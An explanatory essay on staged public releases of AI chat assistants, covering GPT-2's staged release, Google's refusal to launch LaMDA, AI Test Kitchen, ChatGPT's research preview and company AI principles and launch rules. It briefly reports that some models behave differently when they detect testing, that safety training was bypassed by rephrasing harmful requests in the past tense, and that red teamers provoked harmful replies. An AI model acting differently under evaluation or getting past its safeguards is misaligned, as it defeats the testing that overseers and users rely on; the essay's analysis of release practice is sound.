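# Releasing AI Chat Assistants to the Public as Experiments: Staged Launches and Published AI Principles

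## What counts as a public experiment, and what AI principles are

A chat assistant is a product in which people converse with a large language model in ordinary language. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous body of it. The best-known assistants are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google (formerly Bard) and Claude from Anthropic. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, it called the product a research preview, and other developers have since used "experiment", "preview" or "beta" for theirs. These are experimental labels, meaning public statements that a product is unfinished and may fail.

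Most of these developers have also published AI principles, the values or rules they say they follow in building and releasing AI, and have cited them to justify launching or withholding a product. Neither practice is easy to judge from its wording. An "experiment" can be a trial with selected participants and a question to settle, or an ordinary launch with a disclaimer. "Principles" can mean a page of values or a rule that can block a launch. Telling these apart requires some understanding of how a chat assistant works and what its developer can learn about it before release.

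### How a chat assistant is built, and why its faults are hard to list

Development starts with pre-training. The developer gathers and cleans text from across the internet, then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but has no consistent way of answering questions. In post-training, people write example answers and rate the model's own attempts, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that raters liked. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model by adding a chat window, web search, and filters that block some questions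 and replies. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is the system that OpenAI built around it and other models.

This process does not produce a list of what the assistant will get wrong. A programmer can read the rules of conventional software, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how a question led to a reply. Users can also type anything, so testers cannot try every input as they could with the boxes on a tax form. Small differences in wording matter, and researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The same question can also get different answers, so one good reply is weak evidence that the next will be good. False statements are as fluent and assured as true ones, so neither users nor testers can spot them by tone.

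Standard tests miss some faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Some faults appear only in use, which is probably the best argument for releasing an assistant to learn about it, and an equally good argument for releasing it to a small group first.

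### The steps of a launch

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes the general method. The developer first gives a small, selected group access to the system, hosted on servers where the developer can update or shut down every instance, and then widens access. A slow release leaves more time to notice problems, and problems found early have reached fewer people. For a chat assistant, the full sequence is roughly as follows.

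| Step | Number of users | Kind of user | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | At most the company's staff | Employees, who know the product's weak points | Everyday work and trial conversations |
| Red teaming | Small | People or programs trying to make the model misbehave | Deliberate attacks, often on assigned subjects |
| Outside testers | A few organisations | Specialists in subjects such as biology or security | Agreed tests over an agreed period |
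| Waitlist | A number the developer sets and can raise | Applicants, sometimes after vetting | Ordinary use under the product's terms |
| Limited countries | Possibly millions | Anyone eligible in the chosen countries | Ordinary use, often in a few languages |
| General availability | No fixed ceiling | Any eligible customer | Whatever the terms allow |

A developer can separately cap the number of exchanges in a conversation at any step. This is useful because a long conversation can move far from anything the testers tried.

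Companies skip steps, merge them or run them in a different order, and every step has blind spots. A red team's findings depend on its members, their instructions and how many rounds of attack they get, so a clean result does not show that the risk is low. Outside testers also have limited time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of an advocacy group's assessment of AI companies, reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before launch was between two and three weeks. But that access included versions without safety filters and without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Assessors also saw the final launch candidates as well as early versions, which matters because the results of testing an early version may not hold for the one that ships.

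The public steps have different gaps. People on a waitlist are volunteers, and are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than later users. A rare fault may not appear among a few thousand of them. A launch in English-speaking countries leaves other languages largely untested, and safeguards sometimes fail in languages that were uncommon in the training data.

A staged release works as an experiment only if a finding at one stage can delay the next. A release that moves from one country to the next on dates fixed beforehand, whatever users report, serves little of the purpose of staging. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI), includes among its examples of safety measures limiting access to vetted users and then expanding it based on monitoring. Partnership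 on AI's *Deployment Guidance*, from a non-profit coalition, similarly advises developers who release in phases to return to the guidance as their plans progress.

### Solaiman's scale, and what a developer can take back

Steps describe how access changes over time. A second question is how much of the system outsiders get at all. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, written at the AI company Hugging Face, set out six levels:

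1. **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system. Google's image generator Imagen was an example at the time.
2. **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the system in parts over a period, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.
3. **Hosted.** The model runs on the developer's servers and people reach it through a simple interface.
4. **Cloud or API.** Programmers send requests to the model from their own software, and can sometimes adapt it.
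5. **Downloadable.** Anyone with permission can copy the weights, but the developer holds back other components, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open.** Every component is available, as with the BLOOM language model.

Solaiman places ChatGPT at the hosted level, towards the closed end of the scale. Staged release is a schedule rather than an amount of access, so a hosted assistant can be released in stages too. Solaiman also treats the choice of who gets access, selected users or everyone, as separate from the choice to host, so a hosted product could have ten users or a hundred million. *Beyond Release* (2025), a follow-up to the scale, argues that real access also depends on resources, usability and usefulness. A free chat window requires no technical skill or expensive computer, so a fairly closed product can reach far more people than a fully open one.

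Hosting does make a large difference to what the developer can undo. Every message to a hosted assistant goes to the developer's machines, so the developer can replace the model for everyone at once or withdraw it by switching it off. Researchers call the deliberate use of this control "structured access", which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as offering capabilities through an interface that lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

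Sites such as GitHub can delete their copies of a model's weights, which will deter casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep running the model, ignore later fixes and retrain it to remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. A developer who wants to publish weights can still go gradually by offering hosted access first, but must keep the weights secret in the meantime. Stability AI tried this with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. By contrast, Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days that year, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. Solaiman reports both episodes.

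Withdrawal has limits even for a hosted product. It stops new conversations but does nothing about advice that a user has already followed or false text that someone has already published.

### Three things "preview" can mean

One word on a product page can refer to three quite different facts about a launch.

- **A warning about quality.** The developer tells users that answers may be wrong or that the service may change. This costs almost nothing and keeps nobody out.
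- **A restriction on access.** Some people who want the product cannot have it, or cannot use it for certain purposes, and the developer enforces the limit.
- **A plan to collect and act on evidence.** The developer has decided what to record, who will examine it, and which findings would delay, change or reverse the next step.

Google's documentation for programmers shows that a release can have one of these features and little of the others. In early 2025 Google clearly warned developers that its experimental models were not for production use, meaning not for products with real customers. It restricted access very little. The models were "available for all users", although a few features, such as image generation, were open only to approved testers. Google said that it released the models to gather feedback and that the lessons informed wider releases, but it gave no measure or result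 that would hold a wider release back. In the same passage it listed another purpose, to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google", which is closer to publicity than to research.

Google's use of the terms "experimental" and "preview" has also changed. In early 2025 the menu of its testing tool labelled experimental models "Preview", so both terms covered the same products. That May, when models in the Gemini app went from "experimental" to "preview", 9to5Google (2025) reported Google's explanation that these were just name changes. By July 2026 Google distinguished the two: a preview model "may be used for production", usually with billing and at least two weeks' notice before withdrawal, while an experimental model was typically still unsuitable for production.

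The reasons for restricting access also need checking. Solaiman notes that rate limits, which cap how much one user can generate, help prevent attacks and keep servers from overloading. A waitlist can serve either purpose too. A company that admits people slowly because it is short of computers is restricting access, but it may have no plan to learn anything from the delay.

The evidence plan is the hardest of the three to verify from outside, because collecting feedback is easier than acting on it. The European Commission's code lists many ways to collect it, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and free access for independent evaluators. A thumbs-down button is enough to collect user feedback, the simplest of these. Collecting feedback becomes an experiment when the developer states in advance what result would change its plans. Many labeled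 releases lack such a plan, though a company can have one without using any label.

### Principles, commitments and launch rules

Published AI principles raise the same difficulty, because the term covers documents that differ widely in how much they constrain decisions. The broadest state values, such as that AI should benefit society or avoid unfair bias. Google's AI Principles of 2018 are the best-known example. Such statements can guide a decision but seldom settle it. If an assistant helps millions of people and misleads some of them, one person could argue that it satisfies a principle of social benefit and another that it violates it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of model weights, argues that release decisions need concrete, testable criteria, "not aspirational principles alone". Before a principle could block a launch, somebody would have to turn it into a test,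 set the failing score in advance, and give a named person the authority to act on the result.

A specific commitment is easier to check. A developer might promise to publish a model card (a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests), to run a certain test, or to let outsiders examine the model. Sixteen developers made commitments of this type at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were kept unevenly. A commitment to publish a document can delay a release only if its deadline falls before the launch and the company treats a missing document as a reason to wait. Even then, a developer can publish alarming test results on time and launch the model without breaking the commitment.

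Internal launch rules bear directly on the release decision because they state when a product may or may not go out. A company can keep these rules private or publish them. Published rules often take an if-then form. Under the framework Meta published in 2025, for example, the company would not release a model rated "high" risk and would stop developing one rated "critical."

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows why it matters who can change a rule. From September 2023 the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote also contained an escape clause, which the company later broadened, allowing it to lower its safeguards if competitors were not matching them. In February 2026 Anthropic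 removed the pause commitment. It argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and that the old rule had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily have got the impression that it was binding itself.

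Williams and Freund were critical at first but later took a more favourable view, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. That seems right, but it also means accepting that the earlier rule probably would not have stopped a launch. They are still uneasy that the rule's replacement, a series of published risk reports, relies largely on Anthropic's account of itself. Anthropic partly addressed this in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside review of those reports and to approve the reviewers.

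A launch rule that could reliably block a release would therefore need a measurable threshold, set before anyone knows how the model scores, and a test good enough to detect that the model has crossed it. The person who applies the rule would also need the power to overrule the people who want to launch, and the company must not be free to rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient. The European Commission's code meets some of these requirements. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a margin for error. If they cannot show that the risk is acceptable, they must withhold the model, restrict it or recall it. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the gain is that companies have to decide what is unacceptable beforehand instead of using their discretion around launch.

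The code is voluntary, and signatories still write their own thresholds. The AI Act behind it is binding, and the Commission's powers to enforce it, including by recalling models, began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But European Commission guidance says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and covers only what the Act calls systemic risks. Company frameworks are similarly narrow. Most deal with weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own, so an assistant that invents facts or flatters its users could pass nearly all of them. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is a partial exception because its framework also covers harm in ordinary use, such as discriminatory answers and insecure code.

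## Google's refusal to release LaMDA, and the restricted demos of 2022

Nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google described a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. It kept the chatbot, first called Meena and later LaMDA, from the public until August 2022. A former manager on the project has said that executives cited the company's AI Principles as the reason. If so, this was a rare case in which a broad statement of values was enough to block a launch.

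### The principles of 2018

The principles came out of a dispute about military work. Google had a US Defense Department contract, called Project Maven, to analyse drone footage with AI. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, and Google reportedly agreed not to renew the contract. Dozens of workers had resigned in protest by then, as Kelleher (2018) recounts in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

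Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles on 7 June 2018. Pichai and other leaders, including the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had been working on them since the staff backlash began, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018). In Google's wording, AI should:

1. be socially beneficial;
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias;
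3. be built and tested for safety;
4. be accountable to people;
5. incorporate privacy design principles;
6. uphold high standards of scientific excellence;
7. be made available for uses that accord with these principles.

Google also named four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
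- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Only the exclusion for overall harm has much bearing on a chatbot, and it allowed Google to go ahead despite a material risk of harm if the company believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The objectives on bias and safety apply more directly, since a chatbot can repeat slurs or give dangerous advice. Google addressed accuracy under the objective on social benefit, where it promised to strive to make accurate information available.

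Google called its AI principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". But they contain no test, score or named decision-maker. They set no limit on how many replies in a thousand may be offensive, and they don't specify whether a chatbot must be as accurate as a search engine or only as accurate as a well-read friend.

In its safety objective, Google said that in appropriate cases it would test AI "in constrained environments" and monitor it after deployment. A restricted demo fits that description, so the principles could support a limited release of a flawed chatbot about as well as a refusal to release it.

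### Meena, LaMDA and the refusals

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around the time Google published its AI principles. The public first heard of it in January 2020, when *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as Meena. The researchers had trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Paid online workers then judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. A reply such as "I don't know" is usually not specific. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people. The researchers did not score safety or encourage the workers to provoke the chatbot.

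Google announced its first refusal at the same time. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that the company was not releasing even a research demo, because of the challenges of safety and bias. Oddly, they were still considering releasing the trained model to help other researchers, though it would have been much harder to take back than a demo. MIT Technology Review called withholding the demo "probably a good thing" and recalled Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had begun producing racist abuse within hours of its launch in 2016.

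Most of what outsiders know about the later refusals comes from a Wall Street Journal article of March 2023, which Fox Business carried under the title *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. De Freitas had been working with Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The pair asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, tried to get it into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users, and later asked for a public demo. Executives turned them down repeatedly, at least once because the chatbot did not meet company standards for safety and fairness. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives stopped short of a public demo. Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay, without promising a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies,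 whose chatbots play figures such as Socrates.

The Journal did not name its sources for the three requests, the repeated refusals or Pichai's intervention. De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed, but Shazeer had said in an online video that the two had decided they would probably have "more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the Journal that the Meena team had wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given its model GPT-2. He said Google's leaders rejected the proposal because Meena did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness. Nemade's account is the best evidence that the principles stopped a release, but it covers only the early period. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had reviewed the chatbot many times and had barred wider releases, but said only that it did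 so for "various reasons".

The engineer Blake Lemoine said that Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but dropped the idea after his claim that the chatbot was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google had fired Lemoine and said that his concerns lacked merit. His account also presents his own claim as the reason for Google's decision, so it deserves some caution.

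### How safe and accurate LaMDA was

Google published detailed measurements in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) in January 2022, a few months after De Freitas and Shazeer had left. The paper lists both men as authors and gives outsiders some basis for judging the refusals.

The researchers based their safety measure on the AI Principles. They turned the safety objective's phrase "avoid unintended results that create risks of harm" into a list of forbidden content, including encouragement of self-harm, instructions for violence, medical claims and financial advice. They turned the bias objective into rules against slurs, dehumanising comparisons and claims that one group is inferior to another. They also added rules against harmful misinformation and against opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. These rules let a person check a single reply against the principles,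 which the original page had not made possible.

To collect examples, the researchers had people hold about 8,000 short conversations with LaMDA. Some were ordinary chats, some touched on sensitive subjects, and in others the participants tried to provoke a bad reply. Three other workers judged each reply against a set of rules. A reply counted as safe only if, for every rule, at least two of them found no violation. LaMDA was trained on these judgements to predict whether its own drafts were unsafe. In conversation it generated several candidate replies, discarded those with poor predicted safety scores and sent the best remaining one. The researchers kept 1,458 turns from the provocative conversations out of training and used them for the final test.

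The researchers measured factual grounding separately. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, they counted the share that workers could support from a known source. They excluded replies such as "That's a great idea," which make no such claim. The test covered 784 turns. To raise the score, they taught LaMDA to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator before it answered.

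The table shows results for three model sizes before and after this further training, which researchers call fine-tuning. Parameters are, roughly, the model's weights.

| Parameters | Safe replies, before | Safe replies, after | Grounded replies, before | Grounded replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 53.0% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% | 47.1% | 64.6% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% | 57.9% | 73.2% |

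Making the model bigger did little to improve safety, but fine-tuning cut the largest model's unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%, or about 70 of the 1,458. LaMDA did worse on grounding, where more than a quarter of its replies that made factual claims contained something the workers could not support. In one conversation, it twice avoided a trap by saying that Yuri Gagarin had not landed on the moon, then said he had brought back moon rocks. LaMDA scored lower on both safety and grounding than paid workers who answered the same prompts with search tools.

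These percentages do not measure how often ordinary users would have received a bad reply. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) say in *LaMDA*, Google's post about the work, that the tests were "especially difficult" by design. Ordinary users would probably have seen fewer bad replies. The rules were also so broad that they counted a tip about pensions as unsafe, as well as a racial slur. But the percentages may also understate some problems. The people who provided the safety data were all in the United States and wrote in English. Most of them found common faults but missed rare ones, and the measure could not capture slow effects such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot.

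Scale probably matters more than the exact rate. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary conversation produced unsafe replies at a twentieth of the tested rate, or 0.24%. A demo that gave 10,000 replies would include about 24 unsafe ones. If 500 million Assistant users each received one reply, about 1.2 million would be unsafe.

The safety case for refusing is strong for Google Assistant, where people expect correct answers, and weaker for a small public demo with a clear warning. It is weakest for outside researchers, who would have been few, aware of the risks and well placed to find the rare faults that Google's testers missed. Thoppilan and colleagues called for more diverse testers and for work with trusted partners. In Google's defence, the refusals came before these scores, and the earlier versions were probably worse. Meena had no published safety score, so refusing to open it to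 everyone in 2020 looks reasonable.

The paper set no score at which LaMDA would be ready for release. It suggested that different applications might need different levels of safety, depending on their risks and benefits. Someone still had to decide whether 95.2% was good enough, and for which applications.

### AI Test Kitchen

Google's next step was a much smaller release. In May 2022 it announced an improved model, LaMDA 2, and an app, AI Test Kitchen, where people outside the company could try it. *Google Demos New Conversational AI Model and Opens AI Test Kitchen* (2022) credits feedback from thousands of users with improving the model, and Quartz reports that thousands of Google employees tested it. According to Quartz, Google first planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers. By the time the app opened in the United States on 25 August, members of the public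 could request access on a web page, and Google was admitting them in "small groups", according to SiliconANGLE (2022). Registration opened in Australia in October.

The app did not offer an open chat window. It had three demos, which Chung (2022), the head of Google Research Australia, described in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*:

- **Imagine It.** The user named a place, and LaMDA described it and offered ways to explore it further.
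- **List It.** The user gave a goal or topic, and LaMDA divided it into smaller tasks. For starting a garden, it suggested steps such as picking a style, planting seeds and getting rid of pests, according to *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022).
- **Talk About It (Dogs Edition).** The user could chat freely, but only about dogs. LaMDA was supposed to return to dogs if the user tried to change the subject.

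After a year of internal testing, Google had brought in specialists to attack LaMDA, and they found harmful replies that earlier testers had missed. The model could stereotype people by gender or cultural background. It also had trouble telling harmless prompts from hostile ones, and sometimes failed to answer when a user included certain terms. Google filtered forbidden words and phrases and added techniques to keep conversations on topic. Chung wrote that this had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google said it would use the ratings, unlinked from users' accounts, to improve future products.

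Narrow tasks like these are useful for answering some questions. Failures in the dog demo were easy to recognize because LaMDA only had to stay on the topic of dogs, and thousands of users will think of more ways to change the subject than a small team would. From the other demos, Google could learn whether harmless requests led to offensive replies, such as a description of an imaginary city full of stereotypes, and where its filters blocked too much.

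The restricted demos were much less useful for testing accuracy, where LaMDA scored lower. A description of an imaginary place can't be factually wrong, and a poor list of gardening tasks is more likely to be incomplete than false. Users could mark a reply as untrue only if they already knew it was wrong or checked it. They would usually have missed a confident error about an unfamiliar subject, and might even have rated the reply "nice".

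The restrictions also hid the behaviour Google most needed to see before releasing an open assistant. If a user of the dog demo mentioned feeling suicidal and LaMDA steered the conversation back to dogs, Google would learn that the topic limit worked, but not how LaMDA would have replied without it. People ask an open assistant about medical symptoms and legal disputes, and some talk to it every night for company. A good result in the demos would have justified another demo with more subjects, but could not have shown that LaMDA was ready for conversations like those.

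Chung presented the app as a way to apply the AI Principles, arguing that responsible progress "doesn't happen in isolation" and that outside feedback was now the most helpful step. According to Nemade, Google's leaders had used the same principles to reject a limited release about two years earlier. The model had improved since then, so the two decisions are consistent. But Chung did not say what ratings would lead Google to give more people access to the app or to close it.

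### Safety, reputation and the search business

Decent evidence suggests that Google's caution was sincere. The company gave safety and bias as its reasons in January 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when it had little to lose by holding back. Its researchers then built a measure from the principles and published unfavorable scores for their own model. Google also kept refusing a release when two of its leading researchers were about to leave because of it. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was already a success, Google senior vice president James Manyika was still warning of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as Curry (2022) reported in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*.

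Executives also cited the risk to Google's reputation. At a staff meeting that month, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* says the fear was that people who saw a Google chatbot produce hateful falsehoods might stop trusting Google's search results. The Journal's unnamed sources said that executives also worried about search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company earned in 2022.

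These motives are hard to separate because they usually lead to the same decision. An abusive reply hurts the person who reads it and embarrasses Google. In the few cases where the motives would have led to different decisions, the evidence leans towards reputation. Giving a few outside researchers access would have endangered hardly anyone but could have produced embarrassing findings, and Google refused. It may also have wanted to protect its technology. If Lemoine is right about May 2022, the company dropped a release because of a controversy, without any new test result.

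The clearest case is the decision to release Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, in early 2023. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect because there was so much excitement about chatbots. It also said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, which may have contributed to the decision. But excitement about chatbots is not evidence that a particular chatbot is safe or fair, and Google did not update the principles until February 2025.

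The principles most likely did restrain Google at first, when it had little to lose by waiting. They gave reviewers a legitimate reason to say no and gave researchers something to measure. But nobody had set the score at which LaMDA would be ready, so executives could change their minds once Google had more to lose by waiting. They could do so without breaking the principles, because the first objective allowed Google to consider "a broad range of social and economic factors".

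## OpenAI's staged releases, from GPT-2 to the ChatGPT research preview

The limited release that Google's Meena team wanted had a precedent. Between February and November 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab, published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, and studied the risks between stages. Three years later it opened ChatGPT to anyone who wanted an account. The two releases had little in common as experiments, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now credits GPT-2 with leading the company to the approach it used for ChatGPT.

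### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a given opening for several paragraphs, and on familiar topics such as Brexit about half its attempts were reasonable. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social-media posts, and spam. The company withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published one about a twelfth of the size.

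OpenAI used the word "experiment" for its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, not for the model itself. "This decision, as well as our discussion of it, is an experiment", it wrote, and it said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

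Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the academic response as mostly hostile. Critics said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the ground that researchers have to consider misuse before they release anything.

In May OpenAI published a second size of GPT-2 and began to call the process "staged release". Irene Solaiman, who later devised the scale of release levels, led the company's report on it, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The table draws on that report and on OpenAI's announcements.

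| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main reasons for the step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much less capable than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar, and the risk was well below the full model's |
| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse, and a growing number of useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than the previous size's, and still no strong evidence of misuse |

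OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size. Anyone could download each size on the day it came out, and OpenAI could not take it back. Only four research partners had access to the larger models in advance. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit papers to it 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

### What OpenAI learned between the stages

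Two of the partners, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. They had the model continue a real New York Times article and picked the most readable results. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones. In the same announcement, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and said such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

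Hand-picking shows a model at its best, so Kreps and McCain used a script to filter the outputs in a second study. Readers rated each story's clarity, accuracy and believability, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

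OpenAI said in November that it was more inclined to release the full model because the last increase was small. That is a reasonable argument for the final step, but it only weakly supports the whole sequence, because the last step looked small after OpenAI had already taken the larger one in August. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor can approve a long series of small increases without asking whether the total is acceptable.

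The research on detection was less reassuring. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy in a test where half the samples were synthetic. On a real website, the share of synthetic text would usually be much lower. If one post in 100 were synthetic and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic posts among 10,000. It would also flag 495 posts written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI had said in August that a working system probably needed at least 99.9% accuracy. In November it conceded that 95% was not enough for a detector to work alone, but released the model anyway, partly because access to it would help people build better detectors.

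Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another partner, trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist material. The resulting models could produce consistent propaganda, which showed that the misuse was possible but not that anyone was attempting it.

To look for actual misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of using GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but no sign that they were building anything. The researchers acknowledged that criminal groups and governments would be much harder to observe. The monitoring is therefore decent evidence that amateurs weren't misusing GPT-2, but very little evidence about intelligence services.

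Meanwhile, withholding GPT-2 was becoming less useful. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. One student in Munich decided not to publish a copy, but a pair at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

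GPT-2's staged release was a better experiment than most of what followed. OpenAI decided what to study, gave outsiders early access, published results that counted against release, and said in August that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan for the full model. It never said how bad the finding would have to be. The credibility, detection and propaganda results all gave some grounds for delay, so the decision to release the full model seems to have rested mainly on the lack of visible misuse and on others' ability to build the model themselves.

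### What developers did with GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving selected developers and researchers access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, through an API it hosted. It started with a private beta, reviewed proposed uses and limited how much text each customer could generate. OpenAI could now look for misuse among its own customers and cut them off, whereas with GPT-2 it had searched forums for signs of misuse.

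OpenAI described the results in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, as it had with GPT-2, but went on to stop hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

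Releasing in small stages also let OpenAI test one of its safeguards. It had capped the length of GPT-3's output because past disinformation campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which can boost other misleading content, were the greater danger.

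OpenAI was fairly frank about its mistakes. It had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It had also been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. But it gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases and no estimate of how many it had missed, so outsiders could not tell whether disinformation was rarer than spam or just harder to detect.

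OpenAI had recently ended the waitlist for its API after more than a year, saying it was now more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. ChatGPT was released without a waitlist.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI began building ChatGPT in early 2022 as a way to improve its language models through conversation. Some testers tried it but weren't sure what to talk to it about, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). The company then tried making expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the data and went back to the general one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that he had doubted it would work. "None of us were that enamored by it," he told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

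On 30 November 2022, Altman announced ChatGPT on Twitter with a link that let anyone sign up. He called it an early demo and "very much a research release". In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. The phrase "research preview" appears there once, where OpenAI said ChatGPT would be free during the preview. OpenAI did not say how long the preview would last or what it needed to find out before the preview could end.

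It was much more specific about the faults:

- ChatGPT sometimes gave answers that sounded plausible but were wrong or nonsensical.
- A small change in wording could turn a claim not to know something into a correct answer.
- It was often long-winded and overused certain phrases.
- It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking.
- It sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias, and the filter meant to catch unsafe content would make mistakes in both directions.

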